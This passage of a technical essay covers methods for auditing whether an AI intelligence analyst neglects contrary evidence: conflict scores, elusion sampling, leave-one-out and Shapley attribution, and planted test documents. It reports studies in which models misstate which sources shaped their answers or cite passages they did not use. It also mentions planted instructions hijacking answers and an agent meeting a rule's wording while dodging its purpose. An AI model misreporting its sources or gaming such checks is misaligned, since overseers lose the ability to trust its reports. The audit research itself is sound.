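An intelligence agency can train the network on decades of finished assessments, but the network will also learn any bias in what earlier writers included. If they habitually passed over utility filings, it will rank the electricity contract low and never check whether the assessment covers it. A detector trained on assessments like the 2002 estimate on Iraq would probably have learned to treat evidence against the weapons programs as unimportant. Ranking supporting and contrary sentences separately, with 50 places for each, would at least stop the more numerous supporting sentences from filling the list.

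### Claims whose conflicts go unmentioned

Another kind of check looks in the finished text for claims stated with more certainty than the evidence supports. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits a response into atomic claims and has a language model compare each claim with each source document separately, labelling the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Older factuality scores accept a claim if any document supports it, whereas ConflictScore also counts the documents that contradict it.

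For claim *i*, let *D<sub>i</sub>*<sup>+</sup> be the set of supporting documents and *D<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−</sup> the set of contradicting ones. Over *n* claims, the two measures are

$$\text{CS-C}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[D_i^+\neq\varnothing \text{ and } D_i^-\neq\varnothing\bigr],\qquad \text{CS-R}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+|+|D_i^-|}$$

CS-C is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict, and CS-R is the average share of a claim's documents that contradict it. Lower is better for both. Suppose three reports support the claim "the plant will reopen by summer" and an official's denial contradicts it. The claim counts as conflicted, with a ratio of 0.25. If the writer changes it to "most reporting points to a reopening by summer, though an official denies it", the denial supports part of the claim. Liu and colleagues count partial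 support as support, so the conflict disappears from the score. A writer therefore scores better by acknowledging the other side.

On 2,293 test cases, the method found 90 percent of the conflicts, and 98 percent of the conflicts it reported were real. The cases came from existing collections of contradictory web pages, ambiguous questions and planted falsehoods, where the disagreement is mostly explicit. An electricity contract doesn't explicitly contradict "the plant will reopen by summer", so a model could easily label it irrelevant.

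Liu and colleagues also had three models write short reports on 100 contested topics. GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C was 0.513 with a plain instruction, 0.504 when told to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and 0.502 with detailed rules for doing so. Qwen3-32B scored 0.539, 0.520 and 0.558 under the same three conditions. Telling a model to be balanced seems to achieve very little, but this may be partly due to how the score works. If a report gives each side its own sentence, it is split into two one-sided claims, and both count as conflicted even though the reader has seen both views.

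Showing a model the specific conflicts worked better than a general instruction to weigh the evidence. On a test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9 percent of questions correctly from search results, 86.8 percent with the general instruction, and 89.0 percent after receiving ConflictScore's findings and trying again. Where ConflictScore had detected a conflict, the second attempt corrected 74 percent of the model's wrong answers and made 3 percent of its right answers wrong. One of these new errors was about whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a question on which several official-looking but misleading pages outnumbered the accurate ones. ConflictScore gives all sources equal weight, so a file with many copies of the governor's announcement could produce the same mistake.

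The number of comparisons is the number of claims times the number of documents. An assessment with 60 claims needs 2,400 comparisons against 40 retrieved reports and 300,000 against an archive of 5,000. In practice an agency would check the claims against only the retrieved reports, so the check would leave out any document the search missed.

### The elusion test

Checking only the documents a system used, however carefully, can't establish any limit on how many relevant documents it missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two archives that are identical except that in one of them every unused document is relevant. An auditor who reads only the used documents sees the same thing in both cases and must report the same limit. To be correct for both archives, that limit has to allow for every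 unused document being relevant, so the audit doesn't narrow down how many the system missed.

*A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (Berman, 2026) describes a US federal court reasoning in much the same way in August 2026. The plaintiffs wanted the other side to re-check documents it had already coded as responsive. The court refused because such a review "cannot identify whether documents are missing from a production". Both sides had already agreed to what lawyers call an elusion test, which checks for missing documents by reading a random sample of the discarded ones and counting how many are relevant.

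For the missile plant, suppose 5,000 reports went unused. An analyst reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds none that counts against reopening. If a fraction *p* of the unused reports were contrary, the chance of drawing none in *n* would be about (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

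So the analyst can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the 5,000 unused reports are contrary, but that could still mean about 50 reports. (The exact calculation, which accounts for the analyst never drawing the same report twice, gives 48.) If the analyst had found one contrary report in the sample, the bound would have risen to about 1.6 percent, or nearly 80 reports.

Fifty reports could easily overturn the assessment. In the invented file of 34 reports, losing four contrary ones moved the estimate from 50 percent to over 99 percent. A search can also have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the contrary evidence. If it found 10 contrary reports and missed 48, it found only 17 percent of them.

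Larger samples lower this limit slowly. The analyst would have to read about 1,300 of the 5,000 reports and find nothing relevant to bring it down to 9 missed reports, and about 2,250 to bring it down to 4. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that even an audit that chooses each document based on the previous ones requires reading a number of documents roughly proportional to the size of the pool divided by the number of misses it aims to rule out. An elusion test can therefore reveal that a search has failed badly, but it can't rule out that a single decisive document is missing.

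Dividing the pool into groups makes better use of reading time. If 200 of the unused reports are utility and railway filings, an analyst could read all of them to find out whether any are relevant, then sample the rest. The analyst could treat documents that the model opened and then set aside as another such group. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make a review look more complete than it was, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too.

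If the sample turns up a contrary report and the team improves its search in response, it has to draw a new sample to certify the new search, because it designed that search around the documents in the old sample. The test also doesn't cover material that never entered the archive. In the August case, the court treated documents that the defendants had not collected as a separate set, which the parties had agreed to sample before the review began. A cable held only by another agency is like those uncollected documents, and an elusion test on the CIA's own archive would not detect its absence.

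Analysts can also estimate the number of missed documents without reading the discards. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In its basic form, analysts run several independent searches and count the relevant documents found by exactly one search, *f*<sub>1</sub>, and by exactly two, *f*<sub>2</sub>. The estimated number still unfound is *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>), so if *f*<sub>1</sub> is 8 and *f*<sub>2</sub> is 4, the estimate is 8. The method did well in simulations. It is riskier for contrary evidence, because documents that every search misses for the same reason appear in neither count.

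### Who decides what is relevant

All these calculations assume that a reader can tell whether a document is relevant, but experts often disagree. Grossman and Cormack consider it a good result when an expert who reviews a whole collection finds about 65 percent of the documents that a second expert judges relevant. A majority vote of three experts might reach 75 percent. The clinicians who reviewed OmitEHR's flags agreed on only half of the omissions that either of them confirmed.

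Disagreement loosens the elusion bound. According to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, if a reviewer recognises at least a fraction *r* of the relevant documents, dividing the bound by *r* keeps it valid. With *r* at 0.65, the limit for the missile plant rises from 50 missed reports to 76. The reviewer's misses are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Anyone would recognise the official's denial as contrary evidence, but a tired analyst on the two-hundredth document might overlook an electricity contract.

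The result of this check depends heavily on how the reviewers define a relevant document. The RAGTIME assessors gave the most points to documents with information central to the topic that belonged in a report's first paragraph, and none to those that merely touched on the topic. By that standard, a utility's filing would probably score zero on a question about missiles. For intelligence work, it would be better to ask whether the document would change the estimate. Lin and colleagues describe a similar medical method, MED-OMIT, which weights each omitted fact by its effect on a simulated diagnosis. The officer who asked the question could agree on a definition with the reviewers before anyone sees a draft, and include a few examples of indirect evidence that should count.

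Knowing how the system coded a document can also bias a reviewer. Grossman and Cormack compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They argue that nobody can put a bound on the error in these reviews. An analyst who knows that all 300 documents are discards expects to find nothing relevant in them. Mixing in some documents that the assessment used, with the labels hidden, would remove that cue and show how often the analyst overlooks a relevant document.

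### When the checker shares the writer's blind spots

Most of these methods use a language model for at least one step, because people can't make thousands of comparisons for every assessment. If the checking model overlooks the same documents as the writing model, the check will miss the omissions and give false assurance that the report is complete.

A checker is likely to miss some of the same documents as the writer. If it searches the archive with the writer's retriever, the electricity contract will rank just as low. If it comes from the same family of models, it will probably have the same prior about the plant. In the trial of OmitEHR, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the summaries and judged whether they covered each sentence, so an omission would have gone unflagged if the model had misread the sentence the same way both times.

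Automatic judges can also be too lenient. At RAGTIME, human assessors credited one system with 23 percent of the nuggets, while the automatic judge, which ran on Llama 3 70B, credited it with 50 percent. The human and automatic rankings of systems by coverage agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.55, where 1 means identical order. An agency could use such a judge to choose between two clearly different systems, but not to certify that an assessment covers half of the contrary evidence.

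Using a model from another developer and adding a keyword search to the dense retriever should reduce the overlap between what the writer and the checker miss, though models trained on much the same text may still miss the same things. An agency can measure the remaining overlap with perhaps 100 contrary documents that analysts have identified by hand, including plenty of indirect ones. If the writer and the checker each miss 20 of these, they would both miss about 4 of the same documents if their errors were independent. If they both miss the same 15, the checker is catching only 5 of the 20 documents the writer missed.

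## Testing which documents changed the judgment

Finding out whether the clerk's fuel report changed the model's estimate requires changing the input and running the model again. This takes far more work than asking the model which documents it relied on, so it matters how accurately models answer that question.

### Self-reports and citations

For 200 GroupQA questions, Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right 26 percent of the time. Guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time, since each question had about nine documents.

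Newer models do no better on a related test. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models 1,708 questions, each with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end with a line naming any information their answer depended on. To test whether the suggestion had mattered, they asked each question four more times without it. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the four reruns.

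| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited suggestions that made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

Models may credit documents more readily than they credit a user's suggestions. When Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B passages arguing for a wrong answer, it credited the passage in 98 percent of the cases where the passage had changed its answer, but also in 65 percent of the cases where it hadn't. A model that does this might list the electricity contract among its sources even if the contract hadn't changed its estimate.

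Training on the results of such reruns helps models identify which items were influential. In four open models, it raised balanced accuracy from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on influential and non-influential items, and guessing scores 0.5. With two conflicting items in the prompt, the three models tested reached only 0.75 to 0.79, and an intelligence file may hold hundreds.

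When asked where an answer came from, the four open models tested in *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) didn't check the document again. The researchers let each model answer a question, then deleted or replaced the document in its stored keys and values before asking about the source. The reply never changed. When they instead copied in the stored keys and values of the question and answer from a run with a different document, the reply always matched that other run. These models' accounts of their sources therefore depend on traces left while they were answering. The experiment doesn't show whether those traces are accurate.

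Citations in the text don't reliably show which documents a model used, either. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value such as a date throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original value must have answered from memory. This happened in 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the cases they could decide, depending on the model. The four larger models still attached a citation to between 89 and 100 percent of these answers. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling these answers apart from ones that came from the passages.

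### Removing one document at a time

The leave-one-out test is the procedure Naphade used to grade the model's answers. Let *F* be the file in the context window and *d<sub>i</sub>* one of its documents. For a judgment about whether the plant is reopening (*R*), the effect of the document is

$$\delta_i=\ln\frac{P(R\mid F)}{1-P(R\mid F)}-\ln\frac{P(R\mid F\setminus d_i)}{1-P(R\mid F\setminus d_i)}$$

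where *F* \ *d<sub>i</sub>* is the file without that document. If the model puts the chance of reopening at 62 percent with the fuel report and 71 percent without it, the log-odds are 0.5 and 0.9, so the report's effect is −0.4.

Researchers more often measure the change in the log-probability of the model's whole original answer, as *AttriBoT* (2024) does. This works for any text and doesn't require the model to write a new answer, but it also picks up changes in wording that are unrelated to the judgment. Counting only changed answers misses smaller shifts, because a document can move an estimate from 80 to 60 percent while the answer remains "probably". For an intelligence assessment, the simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage in every run.

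Testing a file of 200 documents takes 201 runs, one with the full file and 200 that each leave out one document. Repeating them in five different orders brings the total to 1,005. At 800 words a report, the model processes about 213,000 tokens per run, or about 214 million for the whole test. Because of the causal mask, removing document 150 doesn't affect how the model processes the first 149, so software can store that part of the computation and reuse it. AttriBoT does this and also substitutes smaller models, though a smaller model may not neglect the same documents.

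Removing the fuel report from an agent's fixed context window shows how much weight the model gave it. Removing the report from the archive and rerunning the whole task also captures its effect on later searches, which can be large. In *DRNOISE*, one false document made GPT-5.4 stop searching early.

A score near zero is hard to interpret. A document can score low because it is irrelevant or because the model learned its content in training and doesn't need the copy in the file (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*). Abbas and colleagues had the same problem. Their leave-one-out scores ranked an answer taken from the passages above one taken from memory only 54 to 67 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. The problem should be smaller for a secret cable, which was presumably never in the training data, than for an old newspaper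 article.

### Documents with the same content

The leave-one-out test fails most clearly when two documents carry the same information. Suppose the file holds the clerk's fuel report and another agency's summary of it. The report is six times as likely if the plant is staying shut, so it should shift the log-odds by −1.79. A model that counts the information once will give the same estimate if either document is removed, because the other remains. Both documents therefore score zero, as they would if the model had ignored them both.

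Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tested whether models can still answer a question about a long report when the passage marked as the source is masked but the same fact appears elsewhere, as when a sentence repeats a figure from a chart. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and masked either the marked passage alone or every passage with the fact. Depending on the model, 41 to 56 percent of the answers stayed correct under the first mask but not the second. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 94 percent stayed correct under the first and 53 percent under the second. Each model had only 25 to 32 questions, all selected because the fact appeared more than once, so the figures don't show how often this happens in an ordinary file.

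The direct fix is to remove all the copies together, which requires finding them. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in a passage, searched for other passages that might contain it, and had the model check each one. Masking the passages found this way had 78 percent of the extra effect of masking every copy that annotators had marked. Over whole documents, the method found only about 55 percent of the pages with copies. Masking every passage that shared a key number or phrase also worked, but it covered three times as much of the page and removed a lot of unrelated evidence.

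Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle copies without a list. Imagine adding the documents to an empty window one at a time and noting how much each one changes the estimate. A document's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order. If *v*(*S*) is the model's log-odds when it has only the set of documents *S*, and the file has *n* documents,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus d_i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup d_i)-v(S)\bigr]$$

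The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in *S* come before *d<sub>i</sub>*. For the fuel report and its summary, whichever comes first gets −1.79 and the other gets zero, so each has an average value of −0.90. The two values add to the full effect, but an auditor who saw only one value would think the model had underweighted the report.

Exact Shapley values are practical only for short lists, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes, because six documents have 64 possible subsets and 200 have about 10<sup>60</sup>. *TracLLM* (2025) describes estimating the values from a sample of random orders, but this still takes about 200 model runs for each order of 200 documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) needs less computation because a language model rates how well each source supports each point in the answer, and the software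 calculates Shapley values from the ratings. But the ratings measure support, so a document that the answering model ignored could still receive credit.

Shapley values can also overstate the influence of contrary evidence. They include the model's behaviour when the context window holds few documents, and models readily accept a document that nothing contradicts. A contrary report could therefore get a large Shapley value from small subsets but barely change the model's judgment when it reads the full file, which is the basis for the policymaker's assessment.

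### Cheaper estimates from sampled removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sources at once. Their method takes a statement that the model has already written and deletes a random selection of sources, each with a probability of one half. It then measures how likely the model is to produce the same statement from what remains. After repeating this a few dozen times, it fits a linear formula:

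$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability of the statement, *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if not, and the weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is that source's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources explain any one statement. In one example, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 99. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hidden instructions that took over a model's answer, their method ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time.

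Planted instructions have a large effect, however, while an audit for neglect must find documents whose effect is too small. A procedure that rounds small weights to zero can't distinguish a document the model underused from one it ignored. There can also be too few runs for the number of sources. *Tokengeist* (2026) used 64 runs on conversations with a median of 77 sentences, so the median conversation had more unknown weights than measurements. Copies are a problem here too. Yuan and colleagues found that a passage with copies elsewhere scored about a third as high as one without.

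*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the input. Its method estimates every leave-one-out score at once, and halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the work. The proof assumes that the combined effects of removing many tokens diminish quickly. The paper's experiments support this assumption for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The method also needs access to the model's internals.

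An agency without that access could start by removing documents in groups. If it divides 200 documents into ten groups of 20, it needs eleven runs to see which groups matter, one with every document and one with each group left out. Testing each document in three of those groups takes 60 more. Each group should contain evidence for only one side, because the effects of removing a supporting report and a contrary one could cancel out.

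### Shuffling the order

An estimate that depends on the order of the documents is partly arbitrary. An evaluator can measure this dependence by running the model on the same documents in several orders and comparing the estimates. Moving the first document to the end of the list after each run eventually puts every document in every position.

Suppose a model reads the documents in five different orders and gives a 60, 67, 55, 71 and 57 percent chance of reopening. The log-odds average 0.5, or 62 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The standard error is then 0.13 for the average of five runs and about 0.18 for the difference between two such averages. Removing a document would have to shift the average by nearly 0.4 for the change to be clearly more than noise. Using the same five orders with and without the document should cancel some of that noise. Language models can also give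 different answers to the same input, so the evaluator should repeat one order five times as well. If those answers vary just as much, the order of the documents isn't causing the variation.

### An audit of six documents

Suppose the context window holds a file of six documents on the missile plant, and the starting odds that the plant is reopening are even. Before the test, analysts agree on a likelihood ratio for each document. The governor's announcement is 3 times as likely if the plant is reopening, and imagery of new roofing is 2 times as likely. The fuel report is 6 times as likely if the plant is staying shut, the electricity contract is 10 times as likely, and a second-hand remark that the plant seems quiet is 1.2 times as likely. The sixth document is another newspaper's copy of the announcement.

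The natural logarithm of each ratio is the effect that document should have. Together, these effects give an 8 percent chance of reopening, but the model's average estimate over five document orders is 62 percent.

| Removed from the file | Proper effect | Estimate without it | Measured effect | Measured ÷ proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's announcement | 0 | 52% | +0.4 | – |
| Copy of the announcement | 0 | 50% | +0.5 | – |
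| Announcement and copy together | +1.10 | 27% | +1.5 | 1.4 |
| Imagery of new roofing | +0.69 | 45% | +0.7 | 1.0 |
| Fuel report | −1.79 | 71% | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Electricity contract | −2.30 | 83% | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| Remark that the plant seems quiet | −0.18 | 67% | −0.2 | 1.1 |

A value close to 1 in the last column means that the document had the influence it should have had. The model used the imagery correctly, gave the announcement some extra weight because it appeared twice, and made little use of the fuel report. The contract had half the effect it should have had, which a reader who looked only at the estimates might miss because removing it still changes the answer by 21 points.

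The remark is weak evidence and should hardly move the estimate, so a large effect can't be the goal. Its measured effect of −0.2 is about the size of the standard error, so the ratio of 1.1 means very little, and a measured effect of zero would have been just as acceptable. If removing the remark had shifted the log-odds by 1.5, the model would have given gossip too much weight. For weak documents, it makes more sense to check that the measured effect is within about 0.4 of the proper effect.

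Analysts won't agree on exact ratios, so they could set a range. If they put the fuel report's ratio between 3 and 10, its effect should lie between −1.1 and −2.3, and −0.4 is too small for any ratio in that range. The ranges have to come from people who haven't seen the model's answer. If the model supplied them, the audit would only compare the model with itself.

To measure selective neglect, we add up the effects of the evidence on each side and divide by what the total should have been. The supporting evidence had a total effect of 2.2 when it should have been 1.79, a ratio of 1.2. The contrary evidence had a total effect of 1.7 when it should have been 4.27, a ratio of 0.4. These ratios serve as *p<sub>i</sub>* in the formula for the slant. If both ratios had been 0.4, the model would have responded too little to evidence in general, but it would not have been selective.

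The audit took 40 runs, with eight versions of the file each run in five orders. It tests only documents in the model's context window. If the search had missed the contract, an auditor who knew about it could add it by hand and run the model again. An effect near −2.3 would mean that the model can use the contract and that the error was in the search.

### Planting a document and reversing one

An evaluator can test the whole system by putting a known contrary document into a copy of the archive and following what happens to it. Zhu and colleagues and *DRNOISE* did something similar with false documents, to see whether agents would resist them. In this test, a good analyst would act on the planted document, which might be a railway's notice that it is removing the track to the missile plant.

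The evaluator can check the system's log to see whether the search returned the notice. To check that the model has read it, the evaluator can copy the session and ask in the copy whether the track is still in place. Removing the notice and rerunning the judgment shows how much the notice affected it, and a coverage check shows whether the final text mentions the notice. Every planted document needs a counterpart of the same length and style that supports the opposite conclusion, such as a notice that the railway is relaying the track. Without the counterpart, the evaluator can't tell selective neglect from ordinary carelessness.

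Suppose the evaluator tests each notice 100 times. The search returns the contrary notice 60 times, the model gives it at least half its proper weight in 30 of those, and the assessment mentions it in 15 of the 30. For the supporting notice, the figures are 80, 60 and 45. The survival rate is therefore 15 percent for the contrary notice and 45 percent for the supporting one, and at each stage the system loses the contrary notice at twice the rate of the supporting one.

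The evaluator needs to vary position in two ways. Inside the context window, the notice can be placed at the start, in the middle and at the end. In the archive, the fact's position within its document matters, so one version might state it in the first line and another on page 30. The evaluator can learn little about other documents from one pair of notices, so twenty pairs with five runs each would be better than one pair with 100 runs.

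A planted document also has to be believable. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B often detected the altered facts, and in about a quarter of its records it gave the value from the passage, added the one it had learned in training and wrote that the source seemed wrong. This is a sensible response to a false document, but it spoils the measurement. Evaluators should plant facts that the model can't have learned in training and that nothing else in the file rules out.

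Reversing a document's stance is a similar test that changes less of the text. The evaluator edits the electricity contract to say that the utility has renewed it, and keeps its length, position and vocabulary almost the same. If a renewal is three times as likely when the plant is reopening, the correct shift is from −2.30 to +1.10, a change of 3.4. That is easier to detect than the 2.3 shift from removing the contract. If the estimate doesn't change after the edit, that is strong evidence that the model isn't using the document.

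Abbas and colleagues provide the closest existing model for this test, although they changed values rather than stances. They first edited only the body of each passage and left the old value in some titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. An evaluator therefore has to change every mention, including those in other documents. Larger edits also raised the rate. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6 percent of cases when dates moved by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3 percent when they moved by 120 to 200 years. An implausible reversal would therefore overstate the model's tendency to disregard contrary documents.

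### Swapping a fact and rescoring the summary

All these tests have the model judge the question again. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead keeps the finished summary fixed and changes the source. Changing a fact in the source should make the summary less likely if the summary includes that fact, and should make little difference if it doesn't.

For a summary *S* of *T* tokens and a source *X*, the method calculates the average log-probability per token:

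$$\ell(S\mid X)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t\mid X,s_{<t})$$

It then replaces one fact in the source with up to three alternatives in turn, and averages the drop over the *K* altered sources *X<sub>k</sub>*:

$$\bar\Delta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[\ell(S\mid X)-\ell(S\mid X_k)\bigr]$$

If changing a document only slightly lowers the probability of the model's summary, that suggests the summary omitted what the document said. To test the fuel report, an auditor would change "deliveries stopped on 3 March" to "deliveries doubled on 3 March". A summary that mentions the stoppage should become much less likely, while "logistics reporting is mixed" should be about as likely as before.

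Karkehabadi and colleagues tried this on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair included a chosen fact and the other omitted or blurred it, for example by turning "nearly three quarters" into "a large share". They report AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random summary with an omission as more suspect than a random one without. The method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four open models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best rival method, which checks whether the summary's text implies the fact, scored 0.640.

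Two controls suggest that the method responds to the right fact. The score fell to between 0.533 and 0.553 when the replacements came from other examples, and deleting an unrelated passage gave results close to chance. But deleting the target fact worked about as well as making a single replacement, so the careful replacements may not be necessary.

The main weakness is that rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning also makes the summary less likely. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect, AUROC dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the ranking. Much of the original score therefore came from shared words, so an assessment that described the fuel stoppage in different words from the source could appear to have omitted it.

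The evidence is also limited. Twelve of the 80 pairs had construction defects, although leaving them out changed little, and the method used at most 3,500 characters of each transcript, which is less than one 800-word report. It did best on quantities, with an AUROC of 0.888 on 20 pairs using a single replacement, and worse on the reasons behind decisions, with 0.719 on 24 pairs. It also tests only what the text contains, not what changed the estimate. It would count a contract as omitted if the contract moved the estimate from 80 to 60 percent but the assessment didn't mention it, and it would pass a contract that the assessment mentioned but the model ignored. For now, the method is most useful for deciding which dates and figures a person should check first, from a list of facts that someone else has prepared.

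## Writing the all-sources rule into an AI analyst's specification

An audit can show that the fuel report had only a fifth of its proper effect, but someone has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a failure. That decision belongs in the AI analyst's specification, the document that sets out what the system must do. Some of its clauses become instructions to the model, and others rules in the surrounding software. Copying in Directive 203's phrase about "all relevant information available" would achieve little, because no tester could tell from a log whether the system had complied. Each of the four stages needs a clause specific enough for a tester to see when the system has violated it.

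### Searching for the opposite conclusion

A clause for the finding stage could read:

> Before drafting, the system lists five signs that should appear if its leading conclusion is true and five that should appear if the opposite is true. It searches for each sign separately and logs every query and result.

Instructions to look for contrary evidence helped models in the rule-finding game and several of the search agents tested on fictional archives, though one agent became less accurate. Neither experiment used a large archive or evidence as indirect as the electricity contract, so the case for this clause rests partly on inference.

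*TRACE* (2026) describes a search system for digital archives that keeps searches from influencing one another. The system splits a question into sub-questions, gives each to an agent that can't see what the others have accepted, and merges the results at the end. But its ranking would work badly for contrary evidence, because it puts documents that several agents accepted above those that only one accepted, and the electricity contract would probably turn up in only one search. An agency could keep its agents separate in the same way without using this ranking.

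The clause doubles the number of searches, and at 20 results each it could add 100 documents to the agent's reading. An agent could also follow the wording of the clause but not its purpose by searching for "plant not reopening" in five different wordings, which would mostly return reports it already had. A tester can check for this by counting the documents that only the opposite searches returned. If there are 3 among 100 results, either the opposite searches were too similar to the original ones or the archive holds little contrary evidence. Planting a contrary document in the archive and repeating the searches would help to tell which.

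### Reading each document separately

> The model reads each returned document in a separate context window, without the other documents or any draft conclusion. It records its findings from every document before combining them.

In practice, this could work as follows:

1. The software opens a new context window for each document and gives the model only the question, the two possible answers and that document.
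2. The model fills in a short form with the relevant passages word for word, the side they favour, a likelihood ratio, and any names, addresses and dates.
3. The software checks that every document has a form and that the quoted passages really appear in the document.
4. The software groups forms that trace back to the same original report, so that copies count once.
5. A combining step turns the forms into an estimate, either by adding up the log-likelihood ratios or by giving all the forms to a model.
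6. The model reopens the documents with the strongest ratios on each side and writes the assessment from those, not from the forms.

The verbatim passages in step 2 guard against summaries like "logistics reporting is mixed". *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), written by a US government intelligence analyst, sets a similar requirement for AI tools. Its example is a surveillance report in which a suspect drives through stop lights and goes the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that reports only that the suspect drove "evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation.

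Reading each document separately removes the effect of its place among other documents. It also means that the model has no earlier conclusion of its own that could bias its reading. A fact's position within a document can still matter, for example when it is on page 30 of a utility's filing, and the order of the forms matters in step 5 if a model reads them all together. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that when documents conflict, models give the first one far more weight than the rest.

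Having software add the ratios avoids that problem, but any errors in the ratios carry into the sum. The other option is to run the combining step with the forms in several orders and average the answers. According to *GOLD PANNING* (2025), averaging assumes that errors are independent across orders, but position bias in long inputs makes them strongly correlated. Its proposed method works in rounds, moving the documents that look most relevant so far into the positions where the model judges relevance best. That could put the electricity contract at a disadvantage, because a document that looks irrelevant in the first round gets a worse position in the next.

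### Links between documents

Suppose the utility's filing gives only a street address, and a land record elsewhere in the file shows that the address belongs to the missile plant. A model that reads the two documents separately will find that neither bears on the question. Separate reading may even make the problem worse, because a model with both documents in its context window has a chance of connecting them.

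Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express the trade-off as a product of three fractions:

$$\rho_{\text{system}}=\rho_{\text{task}}\times\rho_{\text{agg}}\times\rho_{\text{model}}$$

The first fraction, ρ<sub>task</sub>, is the share of the ideal score that is possible with perfect forms, and it falls when the answer depends on links between documents. The second is the share of that possible score that the actual combining step achieves with perfect forms. The third is the share of the achieved score that remains when the forms contain a real model's errors. If the fractions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the system achieves 68 percent of the ideal score. A better reading model raises only the third fraction, so it can't make up for a lost link.

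Xu and colleagues also prove that splitting a text works better than reading it whole once the text is long enough, provided that a single model's losses grow faster than the text's length and the loss per piece stays bounded. They tested models such as GPT-4o on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and most lost accuracy rapidly on a search task beyond tens of thousands of tokens. Given GPT-6 Astra's results on long inputs, the length at which splitting becomes better is probably much greater for current models, and may exceed their context window.

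One of their examples, finding the second-smallest number in a long list, is useful for designing the form. Each reader has to return the two smallest numbers in its part, because a reader that returned only its second-smallest could discard the answer. A form that asks only "Does this document say whether the plant is reopening?" would miss the electricity contract in the same way, so the form should also ask for any information about power, staff, transport and supplies. Software could then match addresses and names across forms and send linked documents back to the model to read together.

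### When separate reading improves accuracy

*To Isolate or to Score?* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) compared separate and joint reading in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One test used documents made contradictory by swapping names, and another used ordinary trivia questions. In the full version of separate reading, three agents scored the documents, the model answered from each of the best ones alone, and the answer with the highest total score won. A simpler version picked documents at random and took a plain vote. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

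| Model and test | All documents together | Separate, random choice and plain vote | Separate, with scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, conflicting documents | 13.9 | 50.6 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 29.8 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Mistral 7B, conflicting documents | 18.1 | 24.5 | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 67.6 | 71.5 | 73.7 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that weak models benefit from separation, not from scoring. That is true of Llama, but on conflicting documents separation alone accounted for only 6 of the 25 points Mistral gained. Models that already handled all the documents together well gained nothing. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 60.8 percent to 58.6 percent on conflicting documents. In further tests with models of up to 32 billion parameters, separation was unnecessary but harmless for those that handled the documents well together.

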